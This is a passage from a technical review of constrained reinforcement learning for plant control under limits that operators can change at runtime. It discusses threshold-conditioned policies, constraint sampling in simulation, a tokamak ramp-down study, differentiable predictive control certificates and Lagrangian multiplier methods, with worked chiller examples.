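Yao and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks. In the two Run tasks, robots earned reward for running fast and incurred cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the three Circle tasks, they earned reward for moving around a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. The researchers trained every method with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, then tested with 13 thresholds from 10 to 70 in steps of 5.

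They compared their method with two simpler ones. The first, plain concatenation, appends the threshold to the state and leaves the rest of a standard algorithm unchanged. They applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC) and DDPG. The second trains a separate policy for each threshold and blends the actions of the two nearest policies using the straight-line rule from the chiller example, which it also extends beyond the training range. They trained these policies with PPO and TRPO. All four versions use Lagrange multipliers to enforce the training thresholds.

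The table gives the average violation, which is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Each figure is an average over all the test thresholds, with 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | Appended, SAC | Appended, DDPG | Blended, PPO | Blended, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
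| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

The new method had the smallest violations on four of the five tasks. On Ant-Run, blended TRPO policies had much smaller violations, 0.22 against 3.13, and earned only about 5% less reward. This contradicts the claim by Yao and colleagues that every baseline adapted poorly on the drone and ant tasks. On Drone-Circle, the blended PPO policies were nearly as safe as the new method, but they earned 393 in reward against 631. The new method's lower violations sometimes came with lower reward. On Ball-Circle it earned 711, while SAC with an appended threshold earned 774.

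Removing one component at a time showed that most of the improvement in safety came from the factored value function, which gives better value estimates at untrained thresholds. Without it, violations rose from 0.32 to 8.67 on Drone-Circle and from 3.13 to 10.66 on Ant-Run. Without the two-step update, violations rose less, to 2.36 and 3.51, although reward on Ant-Run fell from 661 to 466.

Four of the test thresholds (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the interval from 20 to 60, so the violation bound does not cover them. The table mixes their results with the rest. An operator who tightens a limit beyond its trained range would want the results at 10 and 15 separately, since an average violation of 3 matters far more at a threshold of 10 than at 70.

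Training on only three thresholds also severely handicaps plain concatenation, because a network can fit the data at 20, 40 and 60 and still do almost anything in between. Yao and colleagues used so few because they wanted a method that needs few thresholds, but a simulator can draw a new threshold for every episode without requiring more episodes. They did test blended TRPO policies with six thresholds. Their average violation over four tasks fell only from 16.72 to 12.49, still far above the 0.69 of Yao and colleagues' own method, and on Car-Circle it rose. That comparison left out Ant-Run, where blending had done best. They report no similar test for concatenation, so the results don't show that it fails when training covers the range densely.

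### A cost allowance is not a temperature limit

The threshold ε doesn't correspond to most of the limits an operator sets. If the limit is "never above 80 °C", the 80 is part of the cost function, so lowering ε makes violations rarer but doesn't lower the limit to 75 °C.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that ε should be zero when a system must never enter an unsafe state. A policy for such a limit would always receive the same ε, so it would need the 80 or 75 as its input instead. Yao and colleagues did not vary that number.

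A budget fits the method better. If the cost at each step is the cooling that chiller 1 supplies, then a budget of 14 unit-hours per shift is a limit on total cost, with ε = 14. The constraint still holds only on average, so equal numbers of 13 and 15 unit-hour shifts would satisfy it.

Splitting the value function is also less natural for a temperature limit. For example, a table can compare temperatures of 76, 81 and 86 °C with limits of 75, 80 and 85 °C, with a 1 wherever a temperature exceeds a limit. Its rows are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Reproducing this table exactly with dot products requires vectors of three numbers, and the required length grows in proportion to the number of temperatures and limits. The distance L − T needs vectors of only two numbers, however many temperatures and limits there are, since it equals (1, −T)·(L, 1). A value function predicts future costs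 and should be smoother than a table of violations, so vectors of moderate length may be adequate. Still, this example is a reason to try a single network that receives the distance to the limit as an input before adopting the factored design.

Later work has mostly continued to use cost allowances. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most methods that learn from recorded data still train for one fixed threshold, and proposes a single policy for many thresholds. *GAS* (2026) compares its own method with the Constrained Decision Transformer, a network whose inputs include the remaining cost allowance. On complex simulated tasks, the older network exceeded tight thresholds and was too cautious at loose ones. *GAS* reports that its method stayed within the allowance across the whole range of thresholds.

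Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, address changes to the cost function itself, such as moving obstacles. They find that current methods have difficulty adapting to these changes. Their value function separates the plant's behaviour from rewards and costs, so when the costs change, only one weight matrix needs updating, not the whole network. This makes retraining fast, but the method is not zero-shot.

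Most of these experiments also do not involve real equipment. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) argues that the field has progressed in idealized settings, while real data sets are small and uniform and often show only part of a system's state. Data from a process plant has all of these problems.

### Limits described in words

If a policy's only constraint input is a numerical threshold, an operator can change the value of that limit but can't add a different kind, such as "don't let chiller 1 change by more than 0.2 per step". One option is to describe the constraint in a sentence, which a large model trained on text and images can convert into a vector for the policy to use as input. Sentences with related meanings usually get similar vectors, so a policy trained on some sentences might respond correctly to others.

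Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested this idea on simulated robot arms. They gave a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" to a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action of an existing controller and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The filter also receives camera images and the robot's position. Its own value function estimates how close the robot will come to a violation after a given action. If this leaves more than a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter samples alternatives and, from those that pass the check, picks the one closest to the original action.

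In the Safe Grab task, the robot moved a block to a target area near three objects, and the sentence named one or two of them as obstacles. Without the filter, the robot always completed the task but hit a named obstacle in 76% of episodes. With the filter, collisions fell to 46% and task completion to 40%. In Safe Wipe, where the robot cleaned a patch of dirt, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to about 6%. Some of this poor performance is due to difficulty in interpreting the images. When the filter received exact object positions and a row of on/off flags for the obstacles, Safe Wipe collisions fell to 48%, though the robot still wiped only 9% of the dirt.

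A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding every object, so Tabbara and colleagues tested for this in scenes with one named and one unmentioned object. They sent the robot towards each in turn. The table shows how often it touched each one, first with objects from training and then with new ones, such as a moka pot.

| Task and objects | Touched the unmentioned object | Hit the named obstacle |
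|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, objects from training | 74% | 26% |
| Safe Grab, new objects | 60% | 52% |
| Safe Wipe, objects from training | 56% | 38% |
| Safe Wipe, new objects | 70% | 56% |

The first figure, which Tabbara and colleagues call a success rate, shows how often the filter allowed harmless contact in this test, not whether the robot finished its task. The difference between the two columns measures how well the filter followed the sentence. In Safe Grab, that difference fell from 48 percentage points with familiar objects to 8 with new ones, so the filter hardly distinguished the named obstacle from the harmless object when the objects were new. In Safe Wipe, both rates rose, meaning the filter intervened less often whichever object the sentence named.

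New colours were easier. When the robot had to pick up blocks in a stated order, it chose correctly in 82% of episodes with three blocks, two of them in new colours, about the same as with the original colours. With four blocks, new colours reduced the figure from 64% to 44%. In another test, the instruction specified a cube when the only object of the right colour was a cylinder, and the robot still picked up the cylinder in 64% of episodes. The user might have meant the cylinder, but in a plant, the controller should request clarification from the operator when an instruction names the wrong pump.

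The new sentences differed from the trained ones only in the object they named. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't transfer between types of constraint, such as from avoiding an object to approaching one, and that it guarantees nothing. To train it, they also had to write, for each type of constraint, a formula that measured the distance to a violation. They tried eleven vision-language models as substitutes for these formulas, but the most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56% of the violations in still images.

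For a plant, translating the operator's sentence into numbers before passing it to the policy may be simpler. Tabbara and colleagues describe earlier work on robot navigation in which a language model turned instructions into a structured specification that a predictive controller enforced. A plant's variables already have names and units, so software could convert "keep chiller 1 under 1.5" into a variable, a direction and a threshold for the operator to confirm. The policy would then not have to interpret wording, but if it had been trained only on caps, it would still not have learned how to meet a rate limit.

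## Randomizing constraint sets in simulation

Engineers can sample new limits for each simulated training episode, append them to the measurements, and use a standard training algorithm. How well the policy stays within its limits depends largely on which limits they sample, and some natural sampling methods produce almost no training data for the cases that matter.

### One training episode

For each episode, the training software goes through these steps:

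1. Draw the plant's physical parameters, such as the load or a machine's efficiency, from ranges wide enough to include the real values.
2. Draw a set of limits and check that some settings satisfy them all.
3. At every control step, give the policy the measurements and the current limits, and subtract a penalty from the reward if the plant violates those limits.
4. In some episodes, replace the limits with a new set at a random step, with the transition period from the specification.
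5. After a batch of episodes, update the policy and draw everything again.

In the chiller example, the power was u1² + 2·u2² and the load was 3. One episode might change the coefficient of u2² from 2 to 2.3 and the load to 3.2. With c as that coefficient, the best uncapped setting is u1 = c·load/(1 + c), which is 2.23 here. At step 40 the software caps u1 at 1.6, and the best setting becomes 1.6 for both chillers. The policy is penalized for each step it runs chiller 1 above 1.6, but only once the cap is in place.

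The penalty has to use the same constraint values as the policy's input. If a bug kept the penalty's cap fixed at 1.5 while the input cap varied, the policy would get the most reward by staying at 1.5 whatever the input.

Changing the limits partway through an episode prepares the policy for when an operator does so during operation. If every episode started within its limits and the limits never changed, training might never include a reactor at 79 °C with a limit of 75 °C. But when changes are frequent and the limit can drop at any step, the policy gets more reward by keeping the reactor cooler than the current limit requires, which reduces production. Starting some episodes with the plant already outside its limits gives similar practice without that incentive.

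Varying the plant parameters teaches the policy to leave a margin below the limit. In a simulator that always responds in the same way, a policy can hold the temperature a fraction of a degree below the limit and never be penalized. If the simulated reactor heats up faster in some episodes than in others, the same policy will break the limit in some of them. This technique, called domain randomization, is a common precaution against plant-model mismatch. Engineers should draw the limits independently of the plant parameters, because if tight caps always came with high loads, the policy could respond to the load and ignore the cap.

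### Caps that never bind

Suppose an engineer trains the chiller policy at a load of 3, with caps on u1 drawn from 2 to 2.5. None of these caps binds, so training doesn't reward the policy for using them. When an operator later enters a cap of 1.5, the policy will most likely still send 2 and exceed it by 0.5. A test with caps from 2 to 2.5 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the policy obeys all of those.

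Drawing L from 1 to 2.5 makes the cap bind in two thirds of episodes. The policy also needs episodes with no cap, since the plant will probably run that way most of the time, and a policy trained only with a cap might be too cautious without one. If 30% of episodes have no cap, the cap binds in 0.7 × 2/3, or 47%, of all episodes, which is still plenty for training.

On a larger plant, the engineer can't work out that share by hand but can measure it, for example by training a policy without limits, running it on the drawn sets and counting the episodes in which it violates a limit. If it does so in only 2% of them, nearly all the training time goes to episodes where a policy can ignore the limits without violating them. Tighter ranges would help, as would more disturbances in the case of a temperature limit that matters only during disturbances.

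The range should also extend a little beyond the limits operators are likely to set, because a network's errors tend to grow outside its training data. The lower end should be the lowest feasible limit, which depends on the load, so the software should sample the load before the limit.

### Tight limits that rarely come together

When a plant has several limits, random sampling can make each one bind often but almost never produce some combinations. Suppose a plant has eight limits and the software draws each one independently and uniformly from its range. Each limit has a 0.2 chance of falling in the tightest fifth of its range. All eight do so in 0.2⁸ of episodes, or about 2.6 per million, and four or more do so in only 5.6%. Operators who tighten limits and forget to restore them, as Boder and others describe, could produce such combinations regularly.

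Correlated draws fix this: the software can first draw an overall tightness between 0 (tightest) and 1 (loosest), then place each limit at random within 0.1 of that value on its own scale. All eight limits then fall in their tightest fifth in about 12% of episodes. But this method never combines one tight limit with seven loose ones, so the engineer would want to mix it with independent draws. Using each method for half of the episodes gives about 61,000 all-tight sets per million episodes.

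Many of those sets may be infeasible, and discarding them changes the distribution of the rest. For the two chillers, where independent draws give an infeasible pair half of the time, a third of the caps on chiller 1 are below 1.5 before rejection, but only a ninth are afterwards, because a tight cap on chiller 1 leaves few feasible caps for chiller 2. Rejection therefore disproportionately removes the caps on which the policy most needs training. Drawing one cap and then the other from the values that remain feasible avoids much of this, if the software alternates which chiller's cap it draws first.

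An engineer could instead keep some infeasible sets, so that the policy learns which limit to give up. The penalties must then follow the operators' ranking of the limits. Infeasible sets also add violations that no policy can avoid, which makes the training signal noisier.

Some engineers may prefer a curriculum, in which training begins with loose limits and tightens them as the policy improves. Otherwise, an untrained policy facing eight tight limits collects heavy penalties whatever it does, and may converge on useless behavior such as hardly running the plant. But if the early limits never bind, the network begins by learning to ignore them, which is the fault in the previous example. Including a few tight limits from the start and keeping some loose ones until the end should reduce both problems.

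### One penalty weight for every limit

A penalty that enforces one limit may be too weak for another. Suppose the reward drops by Q for each unit that u1 exceeds its cap, and chiller 2 always supplies the rest of the load. The power is then 3·u1² − 12·u1 + 18, and raising u1 slightly above a cap of L saves power at a rate of 6·(2 − L). That rate is 3 at a cap of 1.5 and 6 at a cap of 1. With Q = 4, the policy with the best score obeys the cap of 1.5, but at a cap of 1 it runs chiller 1 at 1.33, because up to that point the saving exceeds the penalty. Enforcing every cap in the range requires a Q of at least 6.

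Squaring the excess gives a smoother penalty but never fully enforces the cap. The best-scoring policy exceeds it by 3·(2 − L)/(3 + Q). At Q = 100 this is 0.015 for a cap of 1.5 and 0.029 for a cap of 1, so the violation is again larger for the tighter cap. If an engineer tunes the weight on a typical limit, the policy will therefore exceed the strictest limits by the most.

### A tokamak ramp-down with eight limits

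A detailed example of the whole procedure comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak confines a hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. When the control system loses the plasma, the resulting disruption can damage the machine, so operators end each run with a ramp-down, in which they lower the plasma current gradually. Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, trained a policy to do this for SPARC, a tokamak not yet in operation at the time. (The numbers are those of the 2024 preprint; a journal version appeared in *Communications Physics* in 2025.)

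The simulated plasma started at a current of 8.7 million amperes, and the policy had to bring it below 2 million. The policy controlled how fast the current, heating power and plasma shape changed, and how much fuel entered. Physicists are unsure which values of several plasma quantities lead to disruptions, so operators will want to revise their limits on these quantities as they learn more. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the policy eight limits as inputs.

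| Limited quantity | What it describes | Range of the limit in training |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized internal inductance | How strongly the current concentrates in the centre | 2 to 3 |
| Greenwald fraction | Density relative to an empirical maximum | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Normalized beta | Pressure relative to the magnetic field, scaled by current and size | 0.015 to 0.028 |
| Poloidal beta | Pressure relative to the field that the plasma current creates | 0.25 to 0.4 |
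| Vertical field change rate | How fast the positioning field must change | 0.2 to 0.4 T/s |
| Energy change rate | How fast the plasma's stored energy changes | 20 to 70 MW |
| Shafranov coefficient | The positioning field needed for a given current | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Inverse safety factor | How tightly the field lines twist near the edge | 0.35 to 0.45 |

These inputs are thresholds on the quantities themselves, unlike the cost allowance of Yao and colleagues. Two of them limit rates of change. The preprint gives the ranges but doesn't explain how the software drew values within them. If it drew all eight thresholds independently and uniformly, the strictest combinations were as rare as in the eight-limit example.

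Wang and colleagues needed a fast model of the plasma for training. They simulated 481 ramp-downs with RAPTOR, an existing simulator, fitted their model to 336 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. The model combines physical equations with a small neural network for the part of the voltage behaviour that the equations don't cover well. They ran 2,048 copies in parallel and randomized seven physical parameters, including a factor for how well the plasma holds its heat (from 0.8 to 1.0) and the power level at which the plasma drops from a high-confinement state to a low-confinement one.

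The value function received these parameters, but the policy did not. This is harmless because the deployed controller doesn't use the value function. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, took less than two hours on one graphics card.

For the penalties, they wanted a function close to zero well inside a limit that falls steeply near it. If g is the limited quantity and L its limit, the preprint gives this formula:

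b = log(1 − σ(clip(g/L)))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the clip function keeps the penalty finite. Using the ratio g/L lets one formula handle quantities with different units. As printed, the formula doesn't have the intended shape, because with an ordinary clip it gives −0.69 when g is zero and only −1.31 at the limit. The actual code probably shifts and stretches the ratio first. For example, replacing clip(g/L) with 20·(g/L − 1) would give −0.02 at 80% of the limit, −0.69 at the limit and −4.02 at 120%. This penalty begins before the limit is reached, so it encourages the policy to stay below the limit by some margin.

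Wang and colleagues then ran the policy with a relaxed and a strict set of limits, under a range of physical conditions. It stayed within most of the limits. With the strict set, the internal inductance slightly exceeded its limit near the end of the ramp-down. The policy also had trouble meeting the strict limit on energy change, and increasing the penalty didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that this limit was sometimes physically infeasible, because the plasma loses a lot of energy when it drops to the low-confinement state.

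That explanation is plausible, and the failure of larger penalties is consistent with it. But a policy trained too little on strict limits could fail in the same way. Using an optimizer to search directly for the ramp-down with the smallest violation, under the same physics, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the limit was infeasible, part of the training range included constraints that no policy could satisfy.

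A sensitivity analysis gives better evidence that the policy uses its inputs. Wang and colleagues varied the limits and measured how long the policy took to reach the target current. The time depended strongly on the inductance limit, so the policy must use that input.

Wang and colleagues also transferred the policy to RAPTOR without retraining it, averaging its last five actions to smooth out numerical spikes. They compared it with a fixed schedule that lowered the current steadily at the same average rate. The schedule violated many of the limits, far more than the policy did. The policy slightly exceeded the inductance limit again when it lowered the current very quickly at the end. The energy and vertical-field rates spiked above their limits as the plasma changed state, which they attribute to the simulator's numerics.

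This was a transfer to a more detailed simulator, but that simulator wasn't independent of the training model, which had learned from RAPTOR's data. Wang and colleagues call the use of a relatively simple simulator their biggest limitation. They also don't report separate results for limits outside the training ranges. Later experiments on a real tokamak, in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), used a more cautious method, with trajectories designed in advance.

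The 2024 study had already proposed a similar approach, in which operators would enter new limits, run the policy on a simulator and obtain a complete ramp-down schedule within seconds. They could check the schedule on better simulators before programming it into the machine. However, a fixed schedule can't correct itself. Wang and colleagues optimized such a schedule directly over many random physical conditions. It performed about as well as the policy in their training model, but on RAPTOR it significantly exceeded the inductance limit. The policy, which reacts to measurements, mostly avoided this.

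### Training through a plant model

PPO treats the simulator as a black box. It tries actions, observes the rewards and estimates which changes to the policy would raise them. When the engineer has the plant's equations, the software can calculate those changes directly. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) calls its version of this idea differentiable predictive control.

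Suppose, for example, that a reactor at 79 °C gains 2 degrees per step and coolant removes u degrees, so its next temperature is 81 − u. The limit is 80 °C, and the penalty is the square of any excess. With u = 0.4, the temperature reaches 80.6 °C and the penalty is 0.36. The derivative of the penalty with respect to u is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, so slightly more cooling would reduce the penalty at a rate of 1.2 per degree. The software multiplies this derivative by the derivative of u with respect to each network weight to determine how to adjust that weight. Over many steps, the chain rule carries the same calculation back through each predicted temperature, so a violation at step 20 also changes how the policy acts at step 1.

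The full training problem averages over m sampled scenarios of N steps each:

minimize over W:  (1/mN) Σᵢ Σₖ [ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ, rₖ) + penalty on h(xₖ, pₖ) + penalty on g(uₖ, pₖ) ]

subject to  xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·uₖ  and  uₖ = π_W(xₖ, rₖ, pₖ)

W stands for the network's weights, r for the setpoint and p for the numbers that define the current limits on the state and the control actions. The matrices A and B form a linear plant model. Predictive control optimizes nearly the same objective at each step, but here the software does it once, in advance, for a whole distribution of limits. Explicit model predictive control, an older approach, computes an exact solution for every admissible combination of parameters, but according to Drgoňa and colleagues, the size of that solution grows geometrically with the number of constraints.

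They demonstrated the use of varying limits with a simulated object that had to reach a target without entering an elliptical obstacle. They drew 30,000 combinations of starting point, target and obstacle, and trained on a third of them. Four numbers defined the obstacle, one for its size, one for its shape and two for its centre. As the paper describes it, the policy received the shape and centre but not the size. A policy that doesn't receive the size must either allow for the largest obstacle every time or enter some of the obstacles.

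*Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies* by Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), a follow-up that adds random disturbances, includes all four numbers. Training took about 17 minutes. The trained policy needed 2.6 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 28 milliseconds for an online optimizer that ignored the disturbances.

In the follow-up's general formulation, the policy receives a forecast of the limits over the next N steps. This suits limits that follow a timetable, such as a lower power cap every afternoon. An operator's sudden request comes with no forecast, and a policy trained with one may depend on the advance notice. In training, the engineer can prepare the policy for such requests by filling the forecast with the current limit until the limit changes.

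The method needs a plant model with useful derivatives. Small changes to the network's weights usually don't affect whether a chiller starts or stops, so the derivative for that decision is usually zero and can't be used to improve it. PPO doesn't need the plant model's derivatives.

Newer work still includes limits in the formulation. *SD-DPC* (2026) lists admissible bounds among the possible inputs to the policy and notes that, in practice, only penalties enforce the constraints. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) also includes limits on the state and the control actions among the parameters. To improve feasibility, it adds a barrier, −log(−h + ε), where h is negative inside the limit and ε is a small margin. With ε = 0.01, the barrier is about 0.7 at h = −0.5 and 4.6 at the limit. The logarithm is undefined once h reaches 0.01, so a plant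 that already violates the limit needs another kind of penalty, and the paper combines two types.

### What the guarantees assume

Penalties alone guarantee nothing, so Drgoňa and colleagues add a statistical check. They run the policy r times on random draws and record the fraction μ of successful runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to lie from its true value, then gives the following with confidence 1 − δ:

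probability of success ≥ μ − √( ln(2/δ) / (2r) )

If 10,000 runs all succeed and δ is 0.01, the policy succeeds with a probability of at least 98.4%, at 99% confidence.

Both papers apply the formula loosely. The first gives each run half a point for stability and half for keeping to the constraints. A policy that was always stable but broke a limit in 10% of runs would score 0.95, although only 90% of runs met both conditions. The follow-up corrects this by requiring a run to meet every condition at once. In its first example, however, it sets δ to 0.99 and reports 99% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.9951, based on 33,330 runs. In the formula, a δ of 0.99 means 1% confidence. At 99% confidence, even a policy that succeeded in every run could be certified only to 0.991. The two examples with certified probabilities had fixed limits, and the paper gives none for the obstacle,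 whose limits varied.

The inequality applies to independent runs of a policy that is already fixed. The validation procedure in the first paper checks the policy on the starting states it trained on, where it may do better than elsewhere, so a sound check needs fresh draws. For the obstacle, the software drew 1,000 scenarios and combined each with 100 disturbances, for a total of 100,000 runs. Counting every run as independent gives a margin of 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. But runs with the same obstacle tend to succeed or fail together, so a safe calculation counts only the 1,000 scenarios, which raises the margin to 5.1 points. Reducing that margin requires testing more sets of limits, because adding disturbances to the same scenarios doesn't increase the count.

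The first paper also assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the model, and the second allows only bounded disturbances around a known linear model. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, address model error in a detailed simulation of a house whose heating and cooling respond to electricity prices. They measured their learned model's errors at each prediction step and tightened the temperature limits by a matching margin during training. They then certified the policy on the detailed simulation instead of the learned model. The conventional method had a median certified probability of 0, which is no guarantee. Training the model and the policy together raised the median to 0.814. Stronger certificates required wider margins, and over long prediction horizons the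 margins could leave no permitted temperatures. The tightening allowed for model error and was not a limit an operator could set.

For runtime constraints, the guarantee's most important assumption is that the limits used in operation come from the same distribution as those in the test. Suppose a policy fails whenever all eight of its limits are in their tightest fifth and succeeds otherwise. If the limits are drawn independently and uniformly, its true success rate is 99.9997%, and about three quarters of all tests with 100,000 runs would include no such case. If an operator then tightened all eight limits that far for a week, the policy would fail all week even though the certificate was correct.

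## Lagrangian training with thresholds that can change

An engineer who sets a penalty weight by hand has to make it large enough for the strictest threshold. Lagrangian methods find the weight during training, but normally for a single threshold, which operators may change later.

### A price on cost

The Lagrangian of the constrained Markov decision process moves the constraint into the objective and weights it by a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

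L(π, λ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ] − λ · ( E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] − d )

Training looks for the policy with the highest L when λ takes the value that minimizes L for that policy. If a policy's expected cost is above d, raising λ lowers L without limit, which rules the policy out. If the expected cost is within d, the minimum value of L is the expected reward. The best policy by this measure is therefore the one with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

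For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. What remains is an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc, which, as Girstl and colleagues explain, any method for unconstrained problems can handle. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc, with λ fixed.
2. Measure the policy's average cost J and replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(J − d)), where η is the step size.

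The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned weight on the cost that rises while the cost is above the threshold and can fall once the policy is safely below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) notes that the convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the threshold before λ is large enough.

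For the two chillers at a load of 3, the cost is u1 and the threshold is the cap L. The policy then minimizes 3·u1² − 12·u1 + 18 + λ·u1, which is lowest at u1 = 2 − λ/6. Setting this equal to L gives the right price:

λ = 12 − 6L

For a cap of 1.5, the multiplier is 3. Unlike a penalty that applies only above the cap, the Lagrangian penalizes every unit of u1, so a multiplier that is too high also worsens the result. A multiplier of 6 would lower u1 to 1 and raise the power from 6.75 to 9.

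Suppose the engineers train with the cap of 1.5 and freeze the policy. When the operator lowers the cap to 1.2, the correct multiplier becomes 4.8, but the policy was trained with a multiplier of 3 and keeps sending 1.5. If the operator raises the cap to 1.8, it still sends 1.5 and wastes power. The policy doesn't adjust because the threshold appeared only in the multiplier update, which stopped when training ended. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) describes AC-CORD, an energy-saving controller for mobile networks that discards the multiplier after training.

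Researchers have developed several techniques that can help here:

| Technique | Extra input to the policy | Effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the multiplier from the threshold during training | Threshold | The policy can respond at the next control step |
| Keep updating the multiplier in service | Multiplier | The multiplier moves to its new value over several updates |
| Add proportional and derivative terms to the update | None | The multiplier responds sooner, in training or in service |
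| Track the remaining budget | Budget left | The software corrects the budget left, and the policy can respond at the next step |

### Computing the multiplier from the threshold

An engineer can write the formula λ = 12 − 6L for two chillers, but a larger plant needs a network to learn the relationship. That network needs the state as an input as well as the threshold, because the right multiplier also depends on the load. At a load of 3.4, a threshold of 1.5 requires a multiplier of 4.6. The formula gives 3, which would leave chiller 1 at 1.77, above the threshold.

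Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained such a network for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to reach a minimum speed z while using as little power as possible, so the constraint was on the reward and the objective was to minimize the cost. For each state s, action a and required speed z, the policy maximized:

Q(s, a, z) = λ(s, z) · ( Q_r(s, a, z) − V(z) ) − Q_c(s, a, z)

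Q_r predicts future reward, which here is speed, and Q_c predicts future power use. V(z) is the total reward of a robot that always moves at speed z. Training raises λ(s, z) where the predicted reward is too low and lowers it where the reward is higher than necessary. The policy also receives z, and after training the robot runs without λ, so a new speed requirement takes effect immediately.

The convergence result that Bohez and colleagues cite applies to a single multiplier and requires further assumptions. They give no such result for multipliers that a network computes from the state and threshold. A limit imposed on every state can also be impossible to meet in some states, such as when the robot is still accelerating from a standstill.

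Training used required speeds drawn from 0 to 0.5 m/s, and the tests included one speed beyond that range. The power penalty in the table includes an extra penalty for collisions between the legs and the body.

| Required speed (m/s) | Actual speed minus required speed | Power penalty (W) | Power penalty when trained for that speed alone (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 142 | 127 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 188 | 90 |
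| 0.5 | 0.05 | 361 | 143 |
| 0.6 | −0.04 | 774 | – |

Inside the range, the policy met every requirement on average. Outside it, at 0.6 m/s, the robot moved too slowly and the penalty more than doubled. Bohez and colleagues explain that the robot changed speed mainly by changing its stride, and that strides much longer than those in training made its legs collide. At 0.5 m/s, the single policy for all speeds had two and a half times the penalty of a policy trained only for that speed. They attribute this difference to the simple network architecture.

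A fixed penalty weight did worse across speeds. The weight that met a target of 0.1 m/s exactly left the robot 0.1 m/s too slow when the target was 0.5 m/s. In a separate test at one speed, a single multiplier for all states made the robot swing between too fast and too slow during training, while the state-dependent multiplier kept it close to the target.

The same paper includes a rare experiment on real equipment, in which a robot arm learned to reach targets while keeping a cube visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. The estimated visibility reached the required level after about 200 training steps and stayed there as the arm's reaching improved. The 95% threshold never changed, so the experiment is evidence that Lagrangian training works on hardware, but not that it can handle constraints specified at runtime.

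Yao and colleagues' later method also gives the policy the threshold. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation* identifies a weakness in this design: measurements don't correct the threshold that the policy receives. If the plant differs from the simulator and u1 settles at 1.3 under a cap of 1.2, the policy's input remains 1.2 and the error persists.

### Updating the multiplier in service

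Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the multiplier an input to the policy. In training, the software draws many values of λ and teaches the policy the best action for each. It doesn't need the threshold at all, since λd has no effect on which policy is best. In service, the weights stay frozen, and the controller adjusts λ after every epoch, a fixed number of control steps:

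λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost over the epoch − d))

An operator can change d in this formula at any time. For the chillers, a perfectly trained policy gives u1 = 2 − λ/6. When the cap drops from 1.5 to 1.2, λ starts at 3. In the first epoch, u1 exceeds the new cap by 0.3, so with a step size of 2, λ rises to 3.6 and u1 falls to 1.4. The excess shrinks by a third each epoch, from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.133, and falls below 0.01 after nine updates. If the plant needs two hours per epoch to settle and give a representative average, the nine updates take 18 hours, during which chiller 1 supplies about 1.8 unit-hours more than the cap allows.

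A larger step would speed this up, and a step of 6 would reach the right multiplier in one update. But that value depends on the curvature of the power function, which engineers at a real plant don't know exactly. With a step of 9, the excess would alternate between positive and negative (0.3, −0.15, 0.075), and with a step of 12 or more it would never settle.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost stays within the threshold with probability one, and that the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible gap between the cost of a single step and the threshold. The proof assumes that some policy meets every threshold with room to spare, that B is finite, and that epoch averages are unbiased estimates of the long-run cost. It also assumes that the learned policy is optimal for every multiplier it receives.

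For the cap of 1.2, B is 1.3, so a step size of 2 guarantees a power within 1.69 of the optimum, which is 7.92. Halving the step size halves that margin, but the excess then takes 19 updates to fall below 0.01. The guarantee applies to averages over an unlimited time with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't limit the violation in the first 18 hours. If the operator changes the cap every day, these periods make up most of the operating time.

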